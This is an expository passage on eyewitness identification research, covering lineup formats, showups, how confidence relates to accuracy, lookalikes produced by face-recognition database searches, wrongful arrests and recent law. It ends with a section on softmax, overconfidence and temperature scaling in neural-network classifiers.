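| Witness A | 3.0, 2.7, 2.6, 2.5, 2.4, 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Witness B | 2.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

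Witness A will be more confident than witness B if witnesses judge the face that best matches their memory on its own, but less confident if they judge how far it stands out from the others. B probably should be more confident, because A's lineup may just contain six men who all fit the description well.

In this model, a witness can compare the faces and still reject the lineup if none stands out enough. The danger that worried Lindsay and Wells arises when a witness feels obliged to pick the best match in the set.

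Fillers could also make lineups better than single faces just by drawing some of the wrong picks that would otherwise fall on an innocent suspect. To test whether comparing faces helps apart from this effect, Colloff and Wixted, in *Why are lineups better than showups*, invented a test that shows the suspect among five similar faces that the witness can't choose. In experiments with more than 3,600 people, witnesses still told guilty suspects from innocent ones better than when they saw the suspect alone. This is strong evidence that comparison itself helps.

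It is less clear whether witnesses do anything like subtracting an average. In Seale-Carlisle and colleagues' experiment on format, the comparison model fit the answers only slightly better than a model in which witnesses judge the strongest face alone. The comparison model's advantage was clearer in their experiment on photographs and video. McCormick's (2022) doctoral thesis found that a strongest-face model predicted choices from simultaneous lineups.

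### Do the curves measure memory?

Several critics, including Lampinen (2016) and Smith, Wells and colleagues (2017), objected that a higher ROC curve doesn't necessarily mean witnesses have better information. In their simulations, two procedures could produce different curves even when the underlying memory signals were equally good.

The rule that the first "yes" counts is one reason sequential witnesses can identify the culprit less often even when they remember him just as well. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* includes a simulation of both formats in which culprits' faces are on average 1.5 standard deviations stronger than innocent ones. Using that difference, suppose witnesses in both formats accept any face more than 1.5 standard deviations above the innocent average, and simultaneous witnesses pick the strongest if there are several. In a fair six-person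 lineup without the culprit, an innocent suspect's risk of being picked is 5.7% in either format. When the culprit is there, simultaneous witnesses pick him 45% of the time and sequential witnesses 42%, because sequential witnesses sometimes say yes to a filler before they reach him.

Wixted and Mickes agree that the curves don't always reflect the underlying memory signals, but they don't think this matters for policy. Police want to identify more culprits at a given risk to innocent people, whether the improvement comes from memory or from the rules of the test. Wixted and Mickes are right about policy, but the critics' point matters for the theory, because the first-yes rule could raise the curve without any effect of shared features.

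Mickes and colleagues partly tested this by reanalyzing their sequential lineups. They counted an answer as correct if the witness had said yes to a filler and later, with more confidence, to the culprit. The advantage of simultaneous lineups remained in the laboratory experiment but largely disappeared in the online one. Seale-Carlisle and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because every witness had to watch all nine clips twice before answering, so an early "yes" could not end the test. By their models' estimates, witnesses still discriminated better with simultaneous lineups.

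### Does high confidence mean the same in both formats?

A police chief choosing a lineup format needs to know which one better helps witnesses tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, but a detective who already has a confident identification needs to know how often such identifications are right in the format the witness saw.

The rates that Mickes and colleagues published can be used to calculate both, assuming that half the lineups contain the culprit:

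| Experiment | Format | Culprits identified with 90–100% confidence | Accuracy of those identifications | Accuracy at any confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Simultaneous | 15% | 96% | 92% |
| Laboratory | Sequential | 11% | 97% | 87% |
| Online | Simultaneous | 30% | 92% | 84% |
| Online | Sequential | 24% | 92% | 82% |
| Online, with lookalike | Simultaneous | 24% | 74% | 65% |
| Online, with lookalike | Sequential | 16% | 75% | 65% |

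Confident witnesses were about equally accurate in both formats, but the sequential format produced fewer confident witnesses. A format can make witnesses worse at telling the faces apart without making their confidence less trustworthy, because those witnesses may say "certain" less often.

The match is less precise than it appears in the table. In the laboratory experiment, only about 22 simultaneous and 16 sequential witnesses confidently identified the culprit, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. In Seale-Carlisle and colleagues' much larger experiment, confident identifications were somewhat less accurate in the sequential format, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy differed more at medium confidence. In both formats, confident witnesses were less accurate than in most studies, possibly because some fillers looked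 too much like the culprit.

For a detective with a confident identification, the lineup format therefore matters much less than whether the suspect happens to look like the culprit. In both formats, the lookalike lowered the accuracy of confident identifications by nearly 20 percentage points compared with the other online experiment.

### One face and no fillers

In a showup, police show the witness one person, usually someone stopped near the scene within minutes or hours of the crime. The witness has nobody to compare that person with, and any mistaken identification is of an innocent suspect. Courts and psychologists have long criticized showups as suggestive, but they remain common. *Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups* (Amendola, Mickes and colleagues, 2025) cites a national survey in which 74% of local US police agencies said they used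 them.

Most laboratory research on showups uses photographs and generally finds that confident identifications from showups are less accurate than confident identifications from lineups. In a report by the National Policing Institute, Amendola and colleagues suspected that live showups might work better. They tested 229 visitors to a neuroscience festival in Bristol, aged 8 to 73. Each visitor looked at an actor for about ten seconds from 12 feet away. After a five-minute break, the visitor saw either the same actor in different clothes or another actor of the same sex and race.

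These visitors gave the showup answers used earlier to calculate the area under the curve. Every "definitely" identification was right, compared with 29 of the 36 less certain ones, though rare confident errors remain possible. The test was also easier than identifying a suspect after most crimes, because the visitors knew they would have to remember the face, they had a clear view, and no police officers were standing beside the suspect.

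The presence of officers may greatly affect how well confidence predicts accuracy. In live showups that Eisen and colleagues staged in the field, the suspect stood next to two uniformed officers with his hands behind his back, as if in handcuffs. Their 2017 study found that accuracy fell as confidence rose. In a 2022 study, witnesses were highly confident in half of their false identifications, compared with 27% in laboratory showups. Amendola and colleagues argue that the problem is how police conduct showups, not the showup itself. Eisen's results are consistent with that, but they also mean that an overseer can't apply the Bristol results to a suspect in handcuffs.

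Amendola and colleagues also collected 153 real showups from police in Hartford, Connecticut, and Denver. Since nobody knew who was guilty, a former prosecutor and a police detective rated the strength of all the other evidence in each case, without knowing what the witness had decided. The researchers left out the 11 cases with middling evidence and counted strong evidence as a sign of guilt and weak evidence as a sign of innocence. By this measure, over 90% of the suspects whom witnesses identified most confidently were probably guilty, compared with fewer than half of those whom witnesses identified hesitantly. Witnesses who said "definitely" were not significantly more accurate than those who said "probably".

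This is useful evidence from real crimes, but it probably overstates how well confidence predicts guilt. A confident identification gives police a reason to arrest someone, search him and keep investigating, so it may produce some of the other evidence. Raters who don't know about the identification can't correct for that. Amendola and colleagues also compare their correlation of 0.56 favorably with the 0.41 that Sporer and colleagues found for lineups, even though theirs includes witnesses who rejected the suspect and the 0.41 covers only witnesses who picked someone. When they left out rejections, their own index of how well confidence separated likely guilty from likely innocent suspects fell from 0.41 to 0.22.

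Investigators also choose between using one face and several when they compare a suspect's photograph with security footage. They usually compare the two images directly, which is like a showup that doesn't rely on memory. Yuen (2024), in *Face Matching Lineups*, placed the suspect's photograph among five others. This made suspect identifications more accurate, but only on the assumption that an innocent suspect was no more likely to be picked than anyone else. That assumption may often be false, because police tend to find suspects in such cases by looking for someone who resembles the person on camera.

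### Asking about every face

A standard lineup gives police little information about a suspect whom the witness didn't pick. *Iowa State Researchers Discover Better eyewitness lineup improves accuracy, detecting innocence* estimates that witnesses pick a filler in 24% of lineups and nobody in 35%. In *The Reveal Procedure*, Yilmaz, Lebensfeld and Wilson say that rejecting a lineup may be only limited evidence of the suspect's innocence, and that the witness's confidence in the rejection often adds little. One reason is that a witness who says "I'm 80% sure he isn't here" is judging six people at once. The witness might have found the suspect nothing like the culprit, or might have come close to picking him.

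Smith, Ayala and Ying (2023), in *The Rule Out Procedure*, suggest that the witness first respond to a simultaneous lineup in the usual way, and then rate how sure they are that each person they didn't pick is *not* the culprit. Asking about everyone avoids revealing who the suspect is.

The signal-detection model shows why this could help. Under the assumptions used above for the first-yes rule, and with half the suspects guilty, a witness's rejection of a simultaneous lineup lowers the probability that the suspect is guilty from 50% to 35%. Suppose the witness can also tell police whether the suspect's face is a weaker match than the average innocent face. The suspect's face is a weaker match in about 40% of rejections, and the probability of guilt is then only 12%. In the other 60% it remains at 50%, so those rejections provide no evidence about the suspect. With an ordinary rejection,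 police can't tell which of these two cases they have.

Real witnesses can't report the strength of a memory this precisely, so the benefit would be smaller in practice. But the procedure lets witnesses look at the faces together, which seems to help them tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, and still rate the suspect separately.

### What softmax leaves out

A classifier that reports only softmax shares discards similar information. Take the classifier that sorts photographs into cat, chicken and dog. Suppose one photograph produces logits of 5, 1 and 0, and another produces −5, −9 and −10. In both cases "cat" is ahead of "chicken" by 4 and ahead of "dog" by 5. Softmax depends only on these differences, so the share for "cat" is the same:

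1 / (1 + exp(−4) + exp(−5)) = 0.976

The classifier labels both photographs "cat" with 97.6% confidence. But for the second photograph, all three logits are low, and "cat" is merely the least low. Someone who sees only the 97.6% can't tell the two cases apart.

The log-sum-exp keeps the information that softmax discards. It is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by:

LSE = log(sum of exp(logit *k*) over all classes *k*)

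For the first photograph it is 5.02 and for the second −4.98. The two scores are closely related, because

log(share of class *j*) = logit *j* − LSE

Softmax therefore measures each logit relative to the log-sum-exp of all the logits, much as the comparison model of lineups measures the strongest face relative to the average. Lowering every logit by 10 also lowers the log-sum-exp by 10, so the shares stay the same. Likewise, the difference between the strongest face and the average doesn't change if every face in the lineup becomes equally less familiar.

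A low log-sum-exp doesn't prove that a photograph shows something other than a cat, chicken or dog. Standard training rewards a classifier for giving the right class a large share of the probability. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change any share, so training doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits. Engineers have to test whether that level is lower for unfamiliar pictures, as they do with "energy" scores, which are the log-sum-exp with its sign reversed.

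The parallel with lineups has limits. In a fair lineup, the fillers fit the culprit's description whether or not the suspect is guilty, so a witness loses little by ignoring how well the group as a whole fits. For a classifier, the overall level of the scores may be the only sign in its output that none of the classes is right. A witness can also reject a lineup, while softmax always divides 100% among the listed classes. Results about neural networks therefore have no bearing on which lineup format police should use. That choice requires experiments with witnesses, just as choosing between softmax and an absolute score requires tests of the classifier.

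## Lookalikes, unfair lineups and searches of large face databases

A poor view of the culprit usually makes a witness less confident, because the witness knows the view was poor. Seeing an innocent person with nearly the same face doesn't lower confidence in this way, because the face does match the witness's memory. A blind administrator, a caution that the culprit may be absent and an immediate confidence statement can't prevent the witness from mistaking this person for the culprit. Fillers can help, but only if they resemble the culprit about as closely as the suspect does.

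### Confident witnesses and unfair lineups

Wixted and Wells gathered five sets of results from experiments in which the innocent suspect stood out. Gronlund and colleagues (2012) used an innocent suspect who looked more like the culprit than the fillers did, and Sučić and colleagues (2015) also used unfair lineups. Mickes and colleagues, in the lookalike experiment described earlier, altered a photograph so that the innocent suspect looked almost identical to the culprit. Wetmore and colleagues (2015) used an innocent suspect who only moderately resembled the culprit, and put him in some fair lineups and some where he stood out. In the black-eye experiment, also described earlier, Colloff, Wade and Strange made some lineups unfair by giving only the suspect the distinctive feature.

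The table shows how often the most confident witnesses were right when they picked a suspect.

| Experiment | Fair lineups | Unfair lineups |
|---|---|---|
| Gronlund and colleagues | Not tested | 88% |
| Sučić and colleagues | Not tested | 85% |
| Wetmore and colleagues | 100% | 80% |
| Mickes and colleagues (near twin) | Not tested | About 70% |
| Colloff and colleagues | About 86% | About 66% |

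The best evidence comes from Wetmore's and Colloff's experiments, which compared fair and unfair lineups. In both experiments, confident identifications were about 20 percentage points less accurate with unfair lineups, although accuracy with fair lineups differed between the two. If only 35% of suspects were guilty, as in the Houston estimate, the 66% accuracy of confident identifications from Colloff's unfair lineups would drop to about 51%.

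In Gronlund's data, confident witnesses were still right much more often than hesitant ones. But the researchers had left out some conditions in which witnesses performed near chance. In some of those, the culprit's appearance had changed so much since the crime that his photograph looked less like the man witnesses had seen than the innocent man's photograph did.

An innocent suspect can stand out because he closely resembles the culprit or because the fillers don't. The earlier signal-detection example illustrates the first problem. In that example, witnesses confidently picked 37% of guilty suspects and 2% of innocent ones, and their confident picks were right 95% of the time. If an innocent suspect's face is one standard deviation more familiar than an ordinary innocent face, about 15% of witnesses will confidently pick him, while the figure for guilty suspects stays at 37%. The accuracy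 of confident picks then falls to about 72%, close to what Mickes and colleagues found with their near twin.

Poor fillers can make witnesses more confident in a mistaken identification even if the innocent suspect only modestly resembles the culprit. Charman, Wells and Joy (2011) found that adding "duds", fillers who look nothing like the culprit, made witnesses more confident when they picked an innocent person who resembled him. Horry and Brewer (2016) varied how similar the fillers were to the suspect. Witnesses' confidence depended on how much better the chosen face matched their memory than the other faces did, so less similar fillers raised it. A detective could therefore make a witness more certain just by choosing worse fillers.

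Wixted and Wells also consider an explanation from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both a detailed memory of a face and a general impression, or "gist", such as "about 20, short dark hair, scruffy beard". In a fair lineup everyone fits the gist, so the witness has to use the detailed memory. If only the suspect fits it, the witness can pick him out from the gist alone, and a strong gist can sometimes feel like a vivid recollection. This would explain why witnesses in unfair lineups can feel certain about the suspect rather than just guessing.

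### Michael McAlister

In February 1986, a man wearing a stocking mask and a plaid shirt attacked a 22-year-old woman at an apartment complex in Richmond, Virginia. She pulled up the mask and saw the lower part of his face. Michael McAlister resembled the police sketch made from her description, and police already knew him from minor incidents. According to the NZ Herald, a detective asked him to put on a plaid shirt, photographed him and placed the picture in a photo lineup, from which the woman picked him.

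The lineup did not include Norman Derr, a serial rapist who lived nearby and looked like McAlister. The conviction rested solely on the woman's testimony, and the original prosecutor and the lead detective soon doubted it, according to The Week's *Virginia governor pardons man wrongly jailed 29 years for attempted rape*. McAlister left prison in May 2015 with an absolute pardon, the Mid-Atlantic Innocence Project's *Michael McAlister* reports.

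Wixted and Wells argue that McAlister's resemblance to the culprit wasn't bad luck, because he became a suspect by resembling the sketch. If a witness helps to produce a good likeness and police look for someone who matches it, they will find someone who looks like the culprit, whether or not he is guilty. The witness then sees him in a lineup with fillers who fit only her verbal description.

McAlister was also the only man in the lineup dressed like the attacker, so he would have stood out even if police hadn't found him through the sketch. We can't tell how much of the mistake came from his face and how much from his shirt.

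Chance resemblance can also lead witnesses to make mistaken identifications with high confidence, as R. C. L. Lindsay showed in 1986. But Wixted and Wells expect this to be extremely rare in real cases, and as of 2017 they had found no DNA exoneration that seemed to result from chance resemblance alone. That makes sense if police usually find suspects through fingerprints, tips or a stolen car. An innocent man named in a tip is no more likely than anyone else to look like the culprit, whereas one found by comparing faces very probably does look like him.

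The same 2017 report warned that security cameras would make this second way of becoming a suspect increasingly common. A detective with an image from a shop camera doesn't need a sketch artist, and a computer can compare the image with more faces than any detective could remember.

### How a search finds lookalikes

Suppose a face matcher wrongly reports a match in one out of every million comparisons between different people. This is its false match rate at the chosen threshold. If it compares a probe with every image in a gallery that doesn't contain the right person, then

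expected false matches = gallery size × false match rate per comparison

If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*, where *m* is the false match rate and *N* is the gallery size.

| Gallery size | Expected false matches at one in a million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 24,000 | 0.024 | 2.4% |
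| 12 million | 12 | Over 99.9% |
| 49 million | 49 | Virtually 100% |

The matcher is equally good in every row. A company could truthfully advertise an error rate of one in a million to a police force that would get dozens of false matches from a single search. To bring the expected number of false matches for 49 million images down to 0.024, the force would need a threshold that wrongly passes only about one comparison in two billion. A threshold that strict would make the software miss more of the people who are in the gallery.

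The formula somewhat overestimates false matches in a mixed gallery, because they occur mostly between people of the same sex, similar age and similar ancestry. If only a tenth of the 49 million images showed people like the one in the probe, and nobody else ever matched, the expected number of false matches would be 4.9, and the chance of at least one would still be over 99%.

Some search programs organize the gallery so that they can skip most comparisons, and others adjust each score according to the rest of the gallery. For some of these programs, false positives may not increase with gallery size at all, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, slides that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated in December 2025. NIST, which tests face matchers, therefore recommends testing searches separately instead of predicting their errors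 from one-to-one comparisons.

Matchers keep improving. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company that sells them, announced that it had ranked first in most scenarios of NIST's latest search test, whose largest gallery held 12 million identities. In searches comparing visa and border photographs, it reported that its matcher made over 40% fewer identification errors than the 2025 version. But if a matcher's false match rate fell by 40%, searching a gallery two-thirds larger would produce as many false matches as before.

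When police search without a threshold, a larger gallery produces candidates who look more like the person in the search photo, though not more of them. NIST (2019) noted that larger galleries tend to give higher scores because they contain more similar people. The score of the right person, if present, hardly changes, so the best wrong candidate's score gets closer to it as the gallery grows.

A search can produce a face that a later witness finds convincingly similar, even if the software measures similarity quite differently from the way the witness judges it. Suppose both kinds of similarity follow bell curves and have a correlation of only 0.25. The most similar of 24,000 innocent faces will be about four standard deviations above average by the software's measure, which makes it about one standard deviation more familiar to the witness. As in the example above, high-confidence accuracy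 then falls from 95% to about 72%. With the closest match among 49 million faces, it falls to about 60%. The correlation is invented, so these figures are not forecasts for real cases.

### Who gets falsely matched

A single false match rate can hide large differences between groups. NIST's slides give an example with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The matcher wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the gallery, they can expect false matches for roughly 200 of the women and 8 of the men. Women get nearly all the false matches even though they are a minority in the gallery. An overseer who knew only the average rate, about 10%, wouldn't know that it is about 20% for women and under 1% for men.

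Real differences can be just as large. NIST searched for people from four regions in a gallery of about 350,000 people. In results it highlights from individual algorithms, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women in one case, and about 19 times as common for West African women in another. These figures partly reflect the gallery, which held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women. Dividing each rate by the number of women from that region, as NIST does to estimate the false match rate per comparison, reduces the 200 to about 60 and raises the 19 to about 50. For another algorithm that NIST highlights, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so large differences aren't inevitable.

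According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives occur mainly because two people's faces are similar, and they occur even in pristine photographs. Better cameras therefore won't remove them. An algorithm may be worse at telling apart faces from one group because its training data included too few of them. Poor lighting and bad camera angles mostly cause the opposite error, in which the software fails to match two pictures of the same person.

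In 2019, NIST found that face recognition algorithms' false positive rates often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, NIST saw more false positives for African American women, though not with every algorithm. The algorithms whose error rates differed least between groups were also among the most accurate.

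A police force could set its threshold based on the group with the highest false positive rate, which is one of the measures NIST suggests. This would make false matches rarer for everyone, but the system would also miss more true matches, and the change wouldn't help with searches that don't use a threshold.

### Examiners who choose from the list

In the standard procedure, a trained examiner reviews the list of candidates before police act on the top one. The examiner's task should be easier than a witness's, because the examiner can look at the image instead of having to remember a face.

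Finding the right person among the similar faces that a database search returns is still hard. In one of three studies that Argueta and colleagues review, White and colleagues (2015) gave professional examiners the eight most similar passport photographs that an older face-matching algorithm had found in a gallery of more than a million. The examiners correctly detected the match roughly 70% of the time.

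In one experiment by Heyer and colleagues (2018), face examiners employed by the Australian government worked through lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, they made more false identifications and found the right person less often. A longer list may be more likely to include the right person, but it also gives the examiner more lookalikes to reject. Quicker judgments were more accurate, perhaps because easy matches are quick to recognize.

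Better face-matching software can make the examiner's job harder. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared candidate lists from older and newer software. With the newer software, examiners were worse both at picking the right person when that person was on the list and at rejecting the whole list when they weren't. Older software may include candidates that people can easily rule out, while newer software removes them and leaves the faces that people confuse.

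A newer matcher also puts the right person on the list more often, which could easily outweigh the examiners' extra mistakes. But a force can't measure its examiners' error rate with one matcher and assume the rate will stay the same after an upgrade. Examiners are also more likely to accept a match that the software has suggested (see the section on feedback). They may catch fewer errors than you'd expect from their training, especially if the person sought isn't in the gallery and every candidate is a lookalike.

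### An experiment with three galleries

In a 2026 experiment, Argueta and colleagues, mostly at the University of Notre Dame, tested what happens when the top-ranked face from such a search goes into a lineup. They used only police booking photographs of African American men, the largest group in their dataset, so that the galleries would differ in size but not in sex or race.

The researchers randomly chose eight men to play the culprits. For each man, they used a standard face matcher to search galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images, leaving out all pictures of him. The top result from each gallery became an innocent suspect. Each culprit had four lineups, one with him and one with each of the three lookalikes, all with the same five fillers.

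The 104 participants, all students, each viewed six lineups. Before each lineup, they studied a photograph of the culprit and then sorted eight other photographs into those that showed him and those that didn't, repeating this until they got it right. After a minute's break, they saw the six faces in the lineup one at a time and said yes or no to each. They rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They could change their choice when they saw a later face, but couldn't go back to an earlier one.

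The study produced 622 usable lineups:

| Suspect in the lineup | Lineups | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence in a pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.46 |
| Top match from 500 images | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.80 |
| Top match from 5,000 images | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.44 |
| Top match from 24,000 images | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.18 |

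Participants picked the lookalike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the other two. He also looked much more like the culprit by the software's measure. On a scale where 1 means an identical template, the average similarity was 0.18 for the smallest gallery, 0.25 for the middle one and 0.41 for the largest.

If half the suspects were guilty, about 87% of suspect identifications would be correct with the smallest gallery, 86% with the middle one and 73% with the largest. The value of a pick as evidence falls more sharply. Participants were 6.7 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as the lookalike when the lookalike came from 500 images, but only 2.7 times as likely when it came from 24,000.

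The lineup was unfair with the largest gallery, where the lookalike was picked 20.2% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the average filler. With the two smaller galleries, the gap was small (8.2% against 6.4%, and 8.7% against 6.8%). Assuming a fair lineup and dividing all the picks by six, as many eyewitness studies do, would have put the lookalike's risk of being picked with the largest gallery at about 10%, half the true figure.

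The evidence that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their wrong choices is weaker, although Argueta and colleagues draw that conclusion. Confidence was higher with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but the difference between the largest and the smallest was not statistically significant. Confidence was also slightly lower with the middle gallery than with the smallest, which doesn't fit a steady increase with gallery size.

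The averages also include picks of fillers. With the largest gallery, participants picked someone in 65 of the 104 lineups, choosing a filler 44 times and the lookalike 21 times, so most of the ratings behind the 6.18 were for fillers. Participants may well have been more confident when they picked the lookalike, but we can't tell from an average that combines the two. It would be more useful to know what share of highly confident suspect identifications were wrong at each gallery size.

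The main finding also depends on eight culprits' faces, so one unusually good lookalike could affect it a great deal. The researchers tested the largest gallery only in the second half of the study. For that half, they replaced two of the first six culprits because some images from the gallery had already appeared in their lineups. Differences between the faces or the participants could therefore explain part of the increase. Participants also studied photographs, which is quite unlike seeing a crime.

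Even so, we would expect a doubling from the theory of lookalikes, and the increase remained when the researchers left out lineups where participants changed their minds. Argueta and colleagues expect a larger effect in police searches, since real galleries can hold tens of millions of images. That seems likely, but we can't tell how large it would be from a test that stopped at 24,000.

### Choosing fillers by the same search

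Wixted and Wells propose that when a sketch or a surveillance image led police to the suspect, police should choose fillers who resemble that image, even if the witness also gave a verbal description. An innocent suspect will still look unusually like the culprit, but so will everyone else in the lineup.

The fillers in the Notre Dame experiment didn't meet this standard. They ranked 21st to 25th in similarity among the eligible faces in the 5,000-image gallery, while the most dangerous lookalike ranked first among 24,000. Fillers as close as that lookalike might have halved his risk of being picked, from 20% to about 10%, if they had shared the picks evenly with him and the total number of picks had stayed the same.

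Police can't use the next five faces from the search as fillers. Fillers must be people police know to be innocent, and if the suspect is the wrong man, the culprit may be the second or third candidate on the list. A witness who correctly picked the culprit would then appear to have made a mistake. Police would need to search for fillers among people who could not have committed the crime, such as those who were in prison at the time.

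Software and witnesses may also disagree about who looks alike. The Notre Dame students relied heavily on hairstyle and sometimes rejected photographs of the culprit because his hair was different. Face matchers are meant to focus on more stable features. Five fillers with high similarity scores could therefore still leave the suspect as the only man with braids, so someone needs to look at the lineup before police use it.

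Bergold and Heaton (2018) studied how a large filler database can supply fillers who look too much like the suspect, which leads witnesses to pick fillers more often. Some of those witnesses would otherwise have identified a guilty suspect. I expect most police forces to resist a procedure that makes their lineups harder, but the alternative is a lineup that is easy partly because the suspect stands out.

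Even with better fillers, the search and the witness may both pick the same innocent man because he looks like the culprit. A man whose face matches a camera image of the culprit will probably also match the memory of a witness who saw the culprit. A detective may count the search result and the identification as two independent pieces of evidence when both reflect one resemblance. By contrast, an innocent man's resemblance to the culprit doesn't make a fingerprint or a phone record more likely to point to him.

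### Wrongful arrests

In the case of Robert Williams, police had surveillance video from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched about 49 million photographs with face recognition software, which returned 243 candidates. An examiner chose the ninth candidate. Police then put an outdated driver's license photograph of Williams in a photo lineup, a witness picked him, and police arrested the wrong man.

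The Detroit case of Porcha Woodruff involved similar steps. The search returned an old booking photograph of her. Police then used an old driver's license photograph in the lineup, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim hadn't described the culprit as pregnant. Police could have checked this evidence, which didn't depend on her face, by visiting her once. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

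Counts of such cases differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, from June 2026, reports over a dozen. Both counts are minimums, because a wrongful arrest enters the record only if someone discovers and reports the error. Like counts of DNA exonerations, they can't provide an error rate without the number of searches that led to correct arrests.

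### What lawmakers and courts have done

Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who used facial recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. The law resembles a 2020 recommendation by psychologists that police have evidence-based grounds for suspecting someone before placing them in a lineup.

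The requirement should raise the share of lineups that contain the culprit, which makes every identification more trustworthy. The size of the increase depends on what counts as "other evidence". If living in the same city is enough, the law will exclude few innocent people. The passage that Argueta and colleagues quote also doesn't cover how police choose the fillers, so a suspect who meets the requirement could still stand out in the lineup.

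ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes an arrest in which police allegedly relied on face recognition software alone. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let the suit proceed.

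Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and decided that Kilmer did not have immunity at this stage. He also saw good reason to think that nobody would have issued the arrest warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The ruling doesn't decide whether Kilmer is liable.

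It is unclear whether "uncorroborated" would cover a case like Williams's, where a witness picked the man the search had found. A court could treat that pick as corroboration. The Notre Dame results suggest that it would often be weak corroboration, and weaker still if the suspect looked more like the culprit than the fillers did. To judge its value, a court would need to know how confident the witness was, how police found the suspect, how large a gallery they searched and how they chose the fillers.

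## Miscalibration in neural networks

A classifier's answers at 95% confidence may be right 95% of the time or much less often. Their accuracy depends on how engineers trained the classifier, whether they corrected its confidence afterward, and how closely new pictures resemble the ones they used for the correction.

### How training produces overconfidence

Engineers train most classifiers by reducing a penalty on labeled examples, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the right class. That probability never quite reaches 100%, so the penalty never reaches zero, and a larger lead for the right class always reduces it further.

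Take a classifier with two classes. The table shows the penalty as the right class's logit moves further ahead of the wrong one's.

| Lead of the right class | Confidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |

Even after a network gets nearly all its training pictures right, it can keep reducing the training penalty by scaling up all its logits, which raises its confidence. This also increases the top class's lead on new pictures, including the ones the network gets wrong. Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives the top class a lead of 2 on every new picture, which corresponds to 88% confidence. If it is right 88% of the time, it is well calibrated. If further training doubles every logit, the network may still be right 88% of the time, but it will report 98% confidence.

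In 2017, Guo and colleagues studied a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, the penalty on its predicted probabilities for test pictures rose, while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping earlier would have given better probabilities but more mistakes. Calibration was also worse in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a technique that discourages large weights. Guo and colleagues didn't claim to have proved that these features caused the miscalibration.

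A network of this type had an expected calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer design on the same task. A 152-layer network had a calibration error of 5.5% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. A simple correction reduced the first network's calibration error to 1.3% and the 152-layer network's to 1.9%.

### Temperature scaling

The correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide every logit by one number, the temperature *T*, before they apply softmax:

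share of class *j* = exp(logit *j* / *T*) / sum of exp(logit *k* / *T*) over all classes *k*

Researchers choose the temperature *T* that gives the lowest penalty on labeled pictures they kept out of training. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

The photograph from the section on lineups had logits of 5, 1 and 0 for cat, chicken and dog. Without correction, the classifier labels it "cat" with 97.6% confidence. With *T* = 2, the logits become 2.5, 0.5 and 0, their exponentials are 12.18, 1.65 and 1, and confidence in "cat" falls to 82%. With *T* = 4, it falls to 60%. "Cat" remains the top label each time. Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change which is largest.

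Temperature scaling also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so the method keeps pictures in the same order of confidence. With three or more classes, the order can change. A picture with logits of 6, 5 and 0 has 73% confidence and one with logits of 1.8, 0 and 0 has 75%, but dividing the logits by *T* = 2 changes these figures to 60% and 55%. The method isn't designed to make such changes favor the right answers.

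A very confident error stays very confident after temperature scaling. If the classifier labels a blurred cat "dog" with a logit 12 higher than those of both other classes, its confidence is 99.999% before scaling and still 99.5% at *T* = 2. Temperature scaling brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but an overseer who ranks the outputs by confidence will still find most of the same errors at the top of the list.

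### Newer networks

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that overconfidence depended on the network's design. Two newer designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated, both before and after temperature scaling. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier networks relied on. The amount of training data didn't explain the difference. After temperature scaling, one convolutional network had a calibration error of 0.0185 whether its initial training used 1.3 million pictures or 300 million.

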